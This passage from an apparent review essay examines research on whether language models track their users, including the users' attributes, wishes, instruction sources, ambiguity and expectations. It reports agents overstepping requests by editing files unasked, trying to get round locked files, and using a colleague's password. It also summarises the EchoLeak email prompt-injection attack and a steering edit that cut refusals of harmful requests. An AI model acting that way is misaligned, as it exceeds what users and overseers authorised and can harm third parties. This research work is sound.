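The probe scores therefore don't show whether the model has a user model. The models playing the users had instructions to make the attribute evident, which left almost no room for a probe to identify it more accurately than is possible from the wording alone. Some of the cues were unrelated to the users. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations generated by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those generated by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to 76–90%, so it had partly learned GPT-3.5's style.

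The steering results are better evidence, because a word count can't explain them. For each attribute, Chen and colleagues took 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They pushed the hidden states towards one kind of user and then towards a contrasting kind, and GPT-4 judged which answer was meant for which user. Guessing would have been right half the time. Some effects were unexpected. For example, the model first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but said that no direct flights existed after the researchers set the user's status to low. *What Kind of User Are You?*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues, later reported similar directions in several other open models. These results show that the models can adapt answers to an internal estimate of the user. As with the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, a strong push may exaggerate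 what happens in an ordinary conversation.

Chen and colleagues also tried their probes on 19 real people, who asked for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six messages, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Guessing "adult woman with a degree" every time would have been right on at least 82% of the answers, because all 19 had degrees, at least 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. Over whole conversations, the estimates were more accurate for men (70%) than for women (59%). One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the display showed his estimated gender as female. The estimate was wrong but matched the suggestions, as one would expect if the model were using it.

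In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) used about 27,000 real conversations instead of scripted users, along with 31,000 prompts designed to get harmful answers. They gave three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions about the user in each. The questions covered 13 attributes, including income, emotional state and whether the user meant harm. They used the model's own answers as the labels because they wanted to find how the model represented the user, accurately or not.

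The researchers then ran two copies of the model. One copy read the conversation, and a learned matrix A compressed its hidden state h into 128 numbers. The other copy received only a question about the user, and a second matrix B added those numbers to its hidden state s:

v = A h, then s′ = s + B v.

Training adjusted A and B until the second copy's answers matched those the model gave with the conversation available. The second copy never received the conversation, so everything it needed had to pass through the 128 numbers. Changing these numbers changed what the model said about the user. In Llama-3.1-8B, the answer switched to a chosen alternative 78% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for a random change of the same size. On average, the edits also changed 37% of the answers about other attributes.

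The effects went beyond answers about the user. Changing the estimated intent from hostile to benign lowered the share of harmful requests that Llama refused from 98% to 62%, although the requests stayed the same. Changing the estimated gender had no more effect than a random change. This is good evidence that at least one small model has a user model in a demanding sense, meaning a representation that carries information about the user, affects behaviour and can be wrong.

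Holmov and colleagues also found a reason to distrust studies that use scripted users. Probes trained on explicit statements about the user scored 0.98–0.99 out of 1 on similar statements but only 0.39–0.43 on natural conversations, where probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7. Much of what the models represented was the same for every user. The average across conversations corresponded to a male, European, middle-income user with no political leanings and no harmful intent, though only the estimate of intent was confident. An assistant that falls back on such a default when it knows little about a user would treat most new users roughly alike, which is the coarseness that Gabriel and colleagues worried about.

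None of these experiments tested for the facts that most often decide whether something benefits a user, such as whether the user has an allergy or an eating disorder, or uses a wheelchair. A model could represent a user's age and gender perfectly and still recommend a noodle bar to someone with coeliac disease. Researchers probably chose age and gender because they are easy to label and important for studying bias.

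### Judging advice with the user in view

Developers usually check whether an assistant's advice is safe by having people or another model rate its answers. Raters may miss unsafe advice if they don't know who asked for it. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) defines a user-specific unsafe response as one that is safe for the general population but risky for a particular group. A fasting plan can be such a response.

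Kempermann and colleagues measured how much safety ratings change when the rater has information about the user. They used Reddit posts to write questions about health and money that anyone might ask, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in health care and financial advice invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. OpenAI's o3 then rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for a particular client.

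The answers scored about 5 for a generic user, which counts as safe. They scored 5 or 6 for clients with low vulnerability, but only 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable ones. For clients of medium vulnerability, scores were about a point lower on health questions and unchanged on financial ones. The low scores show how much can go wrong when an assistant gives everyone the same answer, and that a rater with no information about the user wouldn't notice. They don't show that the three models reasoned badly, because the models had not been told anything about the clients.

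Users might close the gap by describing themselves. Kempermann and colleagues tested this by adding one, three or five facts about the client to the question, either in the order users said they would mention them or in order of relevance as judged by professionals. The choice of order made no significant difference. For highly vulnerable clients, the score rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score for a generic user. Five facts may have been too few, or the models may not have made enough use of them. Giving the models all 14 facts would have helped show which explanation was right.

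The study's main weakness is its judge, o3, whose ratings Kempermann and colleagues didn't check against those of human experts. They point out that the pattern was the same for all three models and both subjects, but o3 rated every answer, so the same pattern would appear if o3 simply marked answers down whenever a profile mentioned hardship. They could test for this by including hardships irrelevant to the question.

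For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete chat histories, which included 15,555 conversations about health. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the answers on Kempermann and colleagues' scale, and each conversation got the score of its worst answer. When Gemini had no information about the user, 21–26% of conversations scored 3 or below, which the researchers counted as high-risk.

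They then built a profile of each user from earlier conversations, covering lasting facts such as chronic conditions, family situation and state of mind. Gemini rated the answers again using the profile. They could do this for 5,657 conversations by 427 people.

| Country | Conversations rated both ways | High-risk without profile | High-risk with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,834 | 29.3% | 44.4% |
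| Brazil | 2,772 | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Nigeria | 566 | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| Pakistan | 485 | 36.5% | 51.1% |

With the profile, the judge gave a high-risk rating to about one in four conversations that had seemed acceptable without it. Between 6% and 10% of the conversations that had seemed high-risk changed to acceptable. Some ratings will probably change in both directions whenever a judge rates the same thing twice, so the net rise in high-risk ratings, 13 to 17 percentage points, is the safer figure.

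Conversations about fitness and lifestyle changed most, with a rise of 26 to 30 points. They had looked among the safest, presumably because advice on exercise or diet is harmless for most people. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that fasting carries little risk for a healthy adult but serious risk for someone with an eating disorder, as in the invented case.

In the high-risk conversations the study examined, the user had usually already disclosed the ulcer, the operation or the suicidal thoughts, sometimes in the same conversation. ChatGPT used what it knew to adjust its tone and content, but added no warning or referral. This would mean that it had a model of the user but failed to use it when deciding whether to warn them. It is less clear how often this explains the figures in the table, because the profiles included everything a user had revealed earlier, whether or not the ChatGPT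 of the time could retrieve it.

More capable models didn't solve the problem. The share of conversations rated high-risk without a profile rose from each main model to the next, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, in all four countries, though it fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. The researchers can't fully separate the effect of the model from that of the period in which people used it. They also studied paid volunteers, relied on an AI judge, and had no data on health outcomes. One author read 128 of the conversations rated high-risk without a profile and found a concrete fault in every one, which supports those ratings but not the ones made with profiles.

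### Learning by trial, and asking

An assistant that knows nothing about a new user can suggest something and learn from the user's reaction. This works well for restaurants. If the user dislikes the Thai place, the assistant has spoiled one evening and learned something for next time. The method works badly for the fasting plan, since the assistant learns that a user belongs to the 2% only after the plan has harmed them. It may not learn even then, because a user with an eating disorder might be delighted with the plan and ask for a stricter one.

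AI researchers call the general difficulty safe exploration. Gabriel and colleagues expect widely used assistants to face it often, because new users have different needs and because assistants may create new situations by changing how people live. Their example is a medical AI assistant that responds to a new disease by suggesting an exploratory trial, which leaves participants with lasting ill health.

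Gabriel and colleagues point out that when an assistant is in doubt, no fallback is safe for every user. Ending a conversation may be cautious with one user but dangerous with another who is in distress. Doing nothing can also be worse than acting. In the invented case, an assistant that never suggested fasting would score 0, compared with 0.38 for suggesting it to everybody. A more promising approach is to start with options acceptable for every kind of user the assistant might plausibly be dealing with. For someone who wants to lose weight, that might mean a daily walk before any change to meals.

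The assistant can also ask. *PReMind* (2026), a test of assistants that combine personal memory with images, counts asking or abstaining as part of safe behaviour when evidence about the user is missing. If asking about eating disorders reduces the value to each user by c, because of the time and discomfort involved, and everyone answers truthfully, the average value is 0.98 − c. This is better than recommending the plan to everybody as long as c is below 0.6. If only half of those with a disorder admit it, the average falls to 0.68 − c, and asking is worthwhile only if c is below 0.3. Asking one question about a serious risk will usually be worthwhile, but asking twenty before every dinner booking would not be.

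Giving an assistant personal details takes effort. One participant in Chen and colleagues' study felt strongly about not having to retype the same ones repeatedly. Storing the details saves that effort but reduces privacy. Seven of the 19 participants worried about privacy, some of them about advertisers, and five were uncomfortable seeing what the model inferred about them. An assistant that infers details instead of asking for them doesn't avoid the privacy problem, since *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes inference as both central to personalisation and a growing privacy risk.

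An assistant can reveal information about a user without stating it. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* points out that an agent's visible choices can reveal how stored information influenced them. If an assistant suggests fasting to everyone in an office except one person, the colleagues may guess why. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest keeping profiles on the user's own device, letting them expire, or giving the user control of them. Any of these would limit who can obtain the information, but not what the assistant's behaviour reveals.

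When an assistant gives advice, a warning can sometimes replace a user model. The assistant can describe the fasting plan and add that nobody who has had an eating disorder should follow it. If half of those at risk heed the warning, the average is again 0.68, with almost no effort and without the assistant learning anyone's medical history. This works only if users recognise themselves in the description and make the final decision. A warning isn't enough when the assistant acts for the user, because an assistant that books the table has to know about the wheelchair before booking.

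## Recognising what the user is asking for

Gabriel and colleagues' standard lets an assistant act for a user's benefit only when the user asks, so the assistant has to recognise what the user is asking for. It can get this wrong in several ways. If a user remarks that the new Georgian restaurant looks nice and the assistant books it for Saturday, it has mistaken a comment for a request. If the user asks for a table on Friday and the assistant also cancels a yoga class that clashes with it, it has misjudged what the request covers. If a restaurant emails the user an invitation to reply YES to add a wine pairing, and the assistant replies YES, it has obeyed someone who wasn't entitled to ask. If the user asks on Monday for the first table that comes free but mentions on Wednesday that the babysitter has cancelled, an assistant that books a table on Thursday is acting on a request that no longer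 stands.

### What people say and what they mean

In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice distinguished what a speaker says from what the speaker means by saying it. Hearers infer the meaning from the words by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. "Can you get us a table?" would be a pointless question if the user already knew the answer, so the hearer takes it as a request. Sometimes a remark could have more than one purpose. A user who writes "It's quarter past seven and we're still on the bus" may want the assistant to warn the restaurant, or may just be complaining about the bus.

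Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested whether language models represent this kind of purpose, using messages in which people share something they have made. Some want recognition and others want criticism. All messages about a given object ended with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the sentence before those words differed, and in it the sender either expressed pride or asked for blunt comments. Kwon combined 60 objects with eight wordings of each wish and recorded the hidden states just before the model replied.

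A probe trained on seven pairs of wordings and tested on the eighth identified what the user wanted 100% of the time in Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. A classifier that only counted words scored 48%, about the same as guessing. The probe's accuracy rose from 74% at layer 6 to 100% at layer 24, which suggests that the model works out what the user wants from the sentence and doesn't just carry its vocabulary forward. The final result was the same in five other models. Probes were also right 99% of the time in two models before fine-tuning, so training to predict text was enough for them to learn the distinction.

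The messages that invited criticism contained an instruction and the others didn't, so the probe might have been detecting instructions. Kwon therefore rewrote the messages so that every sender explicitly asked for either celebration or criticism. At the best layer, probes in four models were still right at least 95% of the time, compared with 69% for word counts. In a harder version, senders only implied what they wanted, by mentioning that the object was a birthday present for their mother or that it was going into a portfolio. Probes identified the wish 87–95% of the time, compared with 65% for word counts.

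A birthday present is also a warmer subject than a portfolio, so a probe might be detecting warmth. When Kwon trained a probe only on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones, it scored 83% in Qwen2.5-3B but only 63% in Llama-3.1-8B. The evidence that models infer unstated wishes is therefore weaker than the evidence that they register stated ones. Even the perfect scores come from only 16 opening sentences, repeated with different objects.

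The models often ignored the user's wish for recognition. Kwon counted a reply as honouring that wish if it offered no feedback, and then steered each model towards recognition.

| Model | Honoured the wish by default | Honoured it when steered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

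Only the first three models show a clear failure and a clear recovery. Three people, one of them Kwon, judged a sample of replies without knowing which came from steered models, and mostly agreed with the automatic scores. An explicit instruction worked about as well as steering, raising Qwen2.5-3B's score to 93%. But a vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered the score to 45%, perhaps because the model treated it as encouragement to help.

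In these results, the models seem to have a concept but fail to use it, though the steering evidence is weaker than the probe scores. Kwon compared the learned direction with 48 random ones of the same size in each of two models. None had as large an effect, but in both models the most effective random direction fell short by only one reply out of 24. Steering also reduced the share of requests for criticism that received feedback, from about 80% to about 10% in the two smaller Qwen models. It may have changed the model's representation of what the user wanted, or it may simply have suppressed feedback.

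Kwon also used probes to tell whether someone describing a difficulty wanted support or practical help. The probes were right 71–86% of the time, compared with 57% for word counts, but steering the models along the learned direction changed their replies about as much as steering along random directions. Kwon did not steer the largest model, Qwen-32B, which represented the wish for recognition and acted on it 78% of the time. Like the earlier experiments on hidden states, these tests don't cover the strongest assistants. It is also debatable whether offering a tip to someone proud of a birdhouse is a failure. Kwon measures whether a model acts on the wish for recognition, but doesn't claim that it always should.

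### Whose instructions count

An assistant must also track where an instruction comes from. "Add the wine pairing" is a request if the user types it, but only text if the assistant reads it on a restaurant's website. An assistant that treats the two alike has the concept of an imperative sentence but lacks the concept of its user's request. Security researchers showed how serious this mistake could be with an attack called EchoLeak, in which a malicious email could make an AI system leak confidential files without anyone clicking on anything.

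Most assistants also take instructions from the company that runs the service, through a system prompt that the user usually can't see. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's rules above the developer's instructions, and the developer's above the user's. Web pages, quoted text and tool output have no authority unless someone higher up grants it, as a user does by writing "Do whatever Anna's email asks." A message replaces an earlier one from the same level if it contradicts it or makes it irrelevant. If it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the assistant should assume that the earlier context still matters. Under these rules, the babysitter's cancellation would probably end the request for a table, but only if the assistant saw the connection.

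*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu et al., 2026) tested what eight open models do when the system prompt and the user disagree. It used 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in English and answering in Spanish. When given only one instruction from a pair, every model followed it at least 94% of the time. When the system prompt and the user gave conflicting instructions, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96% for the highest-scoring model.

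A model might follow the system prompt only because it comes first. To check, the researchers put both instructions in a single user message and compared the results. Three models followed an instruction more often when it came from the system prompt, and for Gemma-4-31B the difference was 45 percentage points. The source made almost no difference for two models, one of which has an input format that merges the system prompt with the user's message. The other three, including both Llama models, followed the instruction less often when it came from the system prompt.

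In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on the hidden states predicted which of the conflicting instructions the model would follow with 97% accuracy. Predictions based only on which instructions conflicted and how they were phrased were 80% accurate, so the probe closed about 85% of the remaining gap to perfect accuracy, which Garg calls the headroom. Results for Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b were similar. But a model can encode what it is about to do without representing who is entitled to decide. If these models had one general representation of whose instructions count, a probe trained on one category of instruction should work on others. Such probes averaged 50% on other categories in Qwen2.5-7B, which is no better than guessing, and 56% in gpt-oss-20b. The test is not decisive, because the probes averaged only 68% and 65%, respectively, on new examples from their own category.

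The researchers then steered Llama-3.1-8B on four of the conflicts, using the average of four directions, one learned from each. Among coherent replies, the share that followed the system prompt rose from 13% to 53%, though there was no improvement in two of the eight combinations of conflict and source. Some apparent successes were spurious. In one, the system prompt required the present tense and the user asked for the past, but the steered model wrote in the future tense, which the automatic check counted as the present. The direction that best separated the outcomes raised compliance only to 16%, which fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that good directions for reading are often poor ones for steering.

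These experiments also weaken one of Kwon's arguments. Kwon held that steering changed the represented wish and did not just suppress feedback. His evidence was that the direction for the wish and the direction for giving feedback were nearly unrelated, with cosines of 0.09 to 0.13. But when Balp-Straffon and colleagues used three standard methods to find a direction for the same outcome, the results had average cosines of only 0.02 to 0.30. A low cosine therefore doesn't show that two directions stand for different things.

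All 41 conflicts concerned matters such as format, language and style. A model that ignores a system prompt about bullet points might still obey one that forbids it to spend the user's money. But someone who relies on an assistant to ignore requests in a restaurant's email would want better evidence that it keeps track of who is asking.

### When to ask and when to proceed

Most requests leave something out. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when the request and its context together don't settle which actions the user wants. "Book the usual place" is underspecified for a new assistant, but not for one that has booked the same restaurant every month for a year. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it.

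An assistant that asked about every gap would be useless. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with missing details, recommends asking only when the information is worth more than the interruption costs. Suppose the assistant's best guess at what the user means is right with probability p, a wrong guess costs L, and a question costs c. If q is the chance that the answer would correct a wrong guess, the assistant should ask when

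q(1 − p)L > c.

Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the user wants dinner and not lunch, asking a question counts as a loss of 0.5, and the user's answer would settle the matter (q = 1). If the user can cancel the booking for free, a wrong guess might be a loss of 2. Asking would then prevent an average loss of 0.2, which is less than 0.5, so the assistant should go ahead without asking. With a large deposit, a wrong guess might be a loss of 20. Asking would then prevent an average loss of 2, so the assistant should ask. A vague question such as "Any preferences?" might bring out the right information only a fifth of the time. Even with the deposit, it would prevent an average loss of only 0.4, so the assistant shouldn't ask it.

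Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted to ask clarifying questions either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. It also matters whether a model can use the answer. In *FinInteract* (2026), a test with ambiguous questions about finance, GPT-4o scored 12.1 when it could search for information and 4.6 when it could question the user. GPT-5, a stronger model, improved from 6.4 to 20.2 with the same change.

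Models have tended to ask for clarification too rarely when not prompted to consider ambiguity. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions, more than half of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the question, no model asked for clarification more than about 5% of the time. This is another gap between recognising something and acting on it, but it is smaller than the figures suggest, because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. Some of their correct answers therefore reflect a habit of saying "ambiguous". The models date from 2024 and early 2025 at the latest, and a wrong answer to a trivia question does little harm.

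Recognising what the user wants matters more when an agent works for a long time before the user sees any result. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three agents that search the web and write research reports. They removed the scope, the technical terms and the user's preferences from questions, imitating how real researchers had phrased their first attempts. When all three were missing, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13–18% of cases, depending on the set of questions, and the other two agents did so in at most 2%. In 55–74% of cases, GPT-5.4 showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing.

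The reports from all three agents then scored 26–65% lower against what the original question required. Part of this loss was unavoidable, since nobody can reliably answer a question they haven't seen. In one example, the full question concerned a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsils, the report turned mainly to patients who cough up blood. Checking the citations would not have revealed the problem to the user, because in general the agents' sources supported their claims about as well as before. Stating an assumption and carrying on didn't reliably help. In three of the four conditions, scores fell more when agents did this than when they showed no sign of noticing a gap, possibly because they noticed only the worst gaps.

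Agents in everyday use can behave better than this. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of its stops, 35% were to offer the user a choice of approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague request. This fits the rule above, because a wrong guess usually has worse consequences on a complex task. Anthropic cautions that some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed, and that features of the product may have prompted them. About 5% of users' interruptions were to change the requirements, so an agent may need to repeat a question the user answered at the start.

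### Doing more than the user asked

To measure whether an assistant goes beyond a request, researchers need to decide where the request ends. *OverAct* (2026) distinguishes what the user's words literally entail from what the user would want, and measures overreach only against the first. Across more than 90,000 runs with seven models, it found widespread overreach by that standard. But an assistant that checks the user's calendar before booking a table also goes beyond the literal request, and most users would be glad it did. The study therefore doesn't claim that every excess was unwelcome.

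The scope of a request covers information as well as actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had participants supervise an agent through a scripted day of errands and travel. Its examples of overreach include calling an airport when the task didn't require a call and reading the user's bank activity to help with a trip budget.

The best measurements come from software, where every action leaves a record. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real sessions in which people had worked with a coding agent. They cut each one short and had a language model continue in the user's place, asking only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 edited files in 31 of the sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When one user asked how feasible a change would be,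 DeepSeek replied that it was feasible and that it had already made the change. In another session, Kimi K3 reasoned that the message was a question but might be inviting a solution, and then edited the file.

That reasoning shows some grasp of the difference between a question and a request. The model may have misjudged what the user meant, or judged it correctly and gone ahead anyway. The counts also include harmless edits. A person checked ten of the automatic verdicts and disagreed with three, all of which concerned changes to comments or documents that did not affect the program's behaviour. When the results are weighted to represent the whole set, the person agreed with only 55% of the verdicts that an agent had overstepped, so the number of sessions with edits that mattered may be little more than half the number reported.

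Agents are much more likely to respect a boundary when someone states it. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents harmless jobs such as tidying a folder that contained two junk files and the only copy of some passwords. Claude Code never overstepped when the instructions spelled out what it could touch, but it overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the researchers deleted that passage. Lim and Neo tested three models with a file that the system had locked. The models tried to get round the lock in 87–94 of 100 sessions, perhaps because they took it for a fault. When the researchers added a written rule against editing locked files, two models stopped completely, while Kimi K3 still tried in 13 sessions.

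So these agents can usually follow a limit but often fail to infer one. The concept of a request may not be the main problem, however. Qu and colleagues ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in different products, and its rate of overstepping ranged from 1.1% in one that asks the user before continuing to 27.7% in a more permissive one. The model presumably understood requests equally well in each product, but some products let it act more easily without checking.

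Agents sometimes also act in the name of someone who never agreed to it, and a user can't give permission for this on that person's behalf. When a user's own password had stopped working and a colleague's was in a nearby file, agents used the colleague's in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions. In one of these, the simulated user objected that the work now appeared under the colleague's name and asked whether the agent could undo it. DeepSeek logged in as the colleague again to undo the work.

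### Help that nobody requested

Suppose a user asks an assistant to order more paracetamol and mentions having taken twelve 500 mg tablets since breakfast for a toothache. That is already above the maximum daily dose. The user has asked only for a delivery, but placing the order without comment would put them in danger. Nearly everyone would want the assistant to point out the overdose and tell the user to get medical help at once.

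One could fit the warning into Gabriel and colleagues' account by treating it as implicitly requested, since people generally want to know when they are in danger. But this reasoning has no obvious limit. If whatever a well-informed user would want counts as requested, the assistant may cancel an expensive dinner, end a bad relationship or book a dentist appointment without being asked. The condition about asking is meant to leave users in charge of their own lives, even when they choose badly, but it would then add nothing to the condition about benefit. OpenAI says it lets users override many of its defaults for a similar reason, to avoid being paternalistic.

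It seems better to accept that a warning can be right without a request, and to judge each kind of unrequested help by how much it takes away the user's choice. Telling the user about the overdose leaves every decision with them. Refusing to order the tablets takes away one option, and calling an ambulance against their wishes takes away much more. An assistant that can reach its user seldom needs to go beyond telling them. If a carbon monoxide alarm goes off and the sleeping user doesn't respond, the assistant has good reason to call the emergency services, because waiting for permission could kill the user and a false alarm would lose them an hour's sleep. The assistant has no comparable reason to read someone's bank activity to improve a holiday budget, when it could ask them instead.

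Even warnings have a downside when the assistant misjudges the danger. In one of Kwon's examples, a person shares a raw late-night thought and the assistant responds by checking on their mental state. The person might have been at risk, and missing that could be far worse than annoying someone who was only tired. But a person who gets a risk assessment every time they admit to being exhausted may stop admitting it, and the assistant would then lose information it needs to recognise a real emergency.

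## Predicting what the user expects

An assistant that has understood a request can usually carry it out in several ways, and the user will have thought of only some of them. Gabriel and colleagues therefore include in their definition of an assistant that it should take into account how likely the user thinks each strategy is, and avoid those the user thinks improbable. They suggest that the assistant follow norms that make its behaviour consistent and predictable, though these norms may change as the user learns what it can do. They also suggest that it check in before doing something the user may not expect. Checking in leaves room for creative solutions, because the assistant can propose ideas the user would never have had.

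To "expect" something can mean to predict it, as in "I expect the plumber will be late," or to consider it owed, as in "I expect the plumber to be on time." A user may predict that a booking service will pass her phone number to advertisers, yet still be entitled to have it kept private. Gabriel and colleagues define expectations by what the user thinks is probable, which is the predictive sense and is easier to quantify.

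### Measuring surprise

In information theory, the surprise of an event depends on the probability someone gave it beforehand. If P(s) is the probability that the user gives to strategy s, then

surprise(s) = −log₂ P(s),

measured in bits. A strategy the user was certain of has a surprise of 0, and each halving of the probability adds 1 bit.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a restaurant table for Friday, and the only one left overlaps with her haircut appointment. The assistant must check with her before taking any action with a surprise above 3 bits, meaning one she thinks is less likely than 1 in 8.

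| How the assistant might get a table | User's probability | Surprise | Assistant's estimate of that probability | Estimated surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the restaurant's web form | 0.70 | 0.5 bits | 0.50 | 1.0 bits |
| Phone the restaurant | 0.25 | 2.0 bits | 0.20 | 2.3 bits |
| Cancel the haircut to free the time | 0.05 | 4.3 bits | 0.30 | 1.7 bits |

The assistant cancels the haircut without asking because its estimates of what the user expects are wrong. With the right probabilities, the same rule would have led it to ask first. The rule is sensible, and the assistant may even be right that she would enjoy the dinner more.

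An assistant that is unsure what probability the user assigns to an action should average her possible surprises rather than the probabilities. Suppose it thinks she is equally likely to assign the cancellation a probability of 0.30 or 0.01. Her surprise would be either 1.7 or 6.6 bits, an average of 4.2, so the assistant should ask. If it averaged the probabilities instead, it would get 0.155, which gives 2.7 bits, and it would go ahead.

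The measure has two weaknesses. First, it depends on how finely one divides the strategies. If the user thinks ten restaurants are equally likely, filling in any one restaurant's form has a probability of 0.07 and a surprise of 3.8 bits, and the assistant would check in before doing what she expected. The assistant therefore has to group strategies by the differences she cares about. Second, surprise doesn't depend on whether the event is welcome. A free dessert that she thought had a 1 in 20 chance is as surprising as the cancelled haircut. A threshold in bits therefore works best alongside an estimate of how bad a mistake would be, like the one used earlier for clarifying questions.

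### What makes a good check-in

People want an assistant to check with them before some actions and not others. In *Assistant or Actor* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, participants who wanted no interruption while it searched their files still wanted it to ask before sending an email. The study suggests permission settings like those for phone apps, so that a user could tell the agent always to ask about emails, never to ask about searches, and to ask once about writing files. With such settings, the assistant has to guess less, but designers still need to know what users expect in order to decide which actions deserve a preview.

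For long projects, *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) proposes that the assistant and the user agree at the start on when to check in, for example at a milestone or when something is ambiguous. Participants wanted a lot of control without having to manage the assistant constantly. The assistant can make a check-in quicker by doing some work beforehand, such as finding out whether a salon has a free slot on Saturday.

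The wording of a request for approval also matters. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends naming the specific action and its key details. A user who is asked "Are you sure you want to continue?" learns almost nothing. If the assistant instead asks, "The only table is at six. Shall I cancel your 5.30 haircut and lose the £20 deposit?", she can decide, and if she agrees, the cancellation will no longer surprise her.

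### Keeping track of what the user believes

The 0.05 in the table is the user's probability, and the assistant can't replace it with its own. Once the assistant has decided to cancel the haircut, it can be almost certain that the cancellation will happen. To predict the user's surprise, it needs a belief about what she believes. Sometimes it also needs a belief about what she thinks it knows. For example, she may expect it to leave the haircut alone because she thinks it knows the haircut is for her sister's wedding. If she never mentioned the wedding, her expectation depends on a mistaken belief about what the assistant knows.

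Psychologists test this ability with stories in which a character misses an event, such as someone moving an object, and so has a false belief. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) gave such a task to 41 open models and found that 34% were sensitive to what a character could know, and that larger models were more sensitive. *OmniToM* (2026) tested models as recent as GPT-5 and found that they identified facts stated in a story more reliably than the beliefs of particular characters. Models sometimes answered the final question correctly despite making errors about who knew what, so a model can pass such a test without following every character's beliefs.

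Unlike most characters in these stories, users often state their beliefs outright. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test in which the user writes "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?", so the right answer is yes even if X is false. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises the later published study, which covered 24 models. Those released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and tended to correct the user instead. But when the belief was someone else's ("Mary believes that…"), their accuracy was only 1.6% lower for false beliefs than for true ones. They could evidently separate belief from fact in these cases, so they probably had the concept of a false belief.

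Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated the first-person test on ten newer open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. With "I am certain", the gap was 49 points, while with "I seriously doubt" the models did better on false claims. The five largest models did well when users said they were up to 80% confident. When users said they were 100% confident, these models' accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points. A contradiction would probably surprise these users most.

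The models' written reasoning suggests why they failed. In about 43% of a sample, the model checked whether the claim was true. It then answered correctly for only 25% of false claims, compared with 76% in the rest of the sample. Telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81% for four common expressions of belief, and telling them to check facts lowered it to 37%. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can do the task but confuse it with another one. The wording of the test may encourage this, since someone who asks "Do I believe that?" could plausibly be asking whether they should believe it. The results come from one set of questions, and the closed models behind most popular assistants may behave differently.

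An assistant is often right to correct a user's mistake, but it also needs to remember what the user believed. Suppose a user writes that she is certain her haircut is on Thursday, when it is on Friday. An assistant that registers only the correct date will see a clash on Friday to resolve. It must also register her mistake to realise that she thinks Friday is free and so has no reason to expect the assistant to cancel anything.

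*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf et al., 2026) tested whether models can plan around beliefs instead of only answering questions about them. A model had to give characters certain beliefs, such as Liam thinking that Ava is in the break room, by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. Characters believed what they had seen, so the model had to keep track of what each had witnessed. GPT-5, which is already more than a year old, succeeded in about 80% of tasks. It was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants, although its results varied more than theirs between settings such as a hotel and a military base. Success at these tasks is better evidence of a usable representation than a correct answer to a question.

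All six models, like the human participants, found it easier to give someone a true belief than a false one. Slater and colleagues consider this a good sign for alignment, but creating a false belief also takes more planning, because the model has to hide something. An assistant uses the same ability whether it tells a user about a clash or hides it from her.

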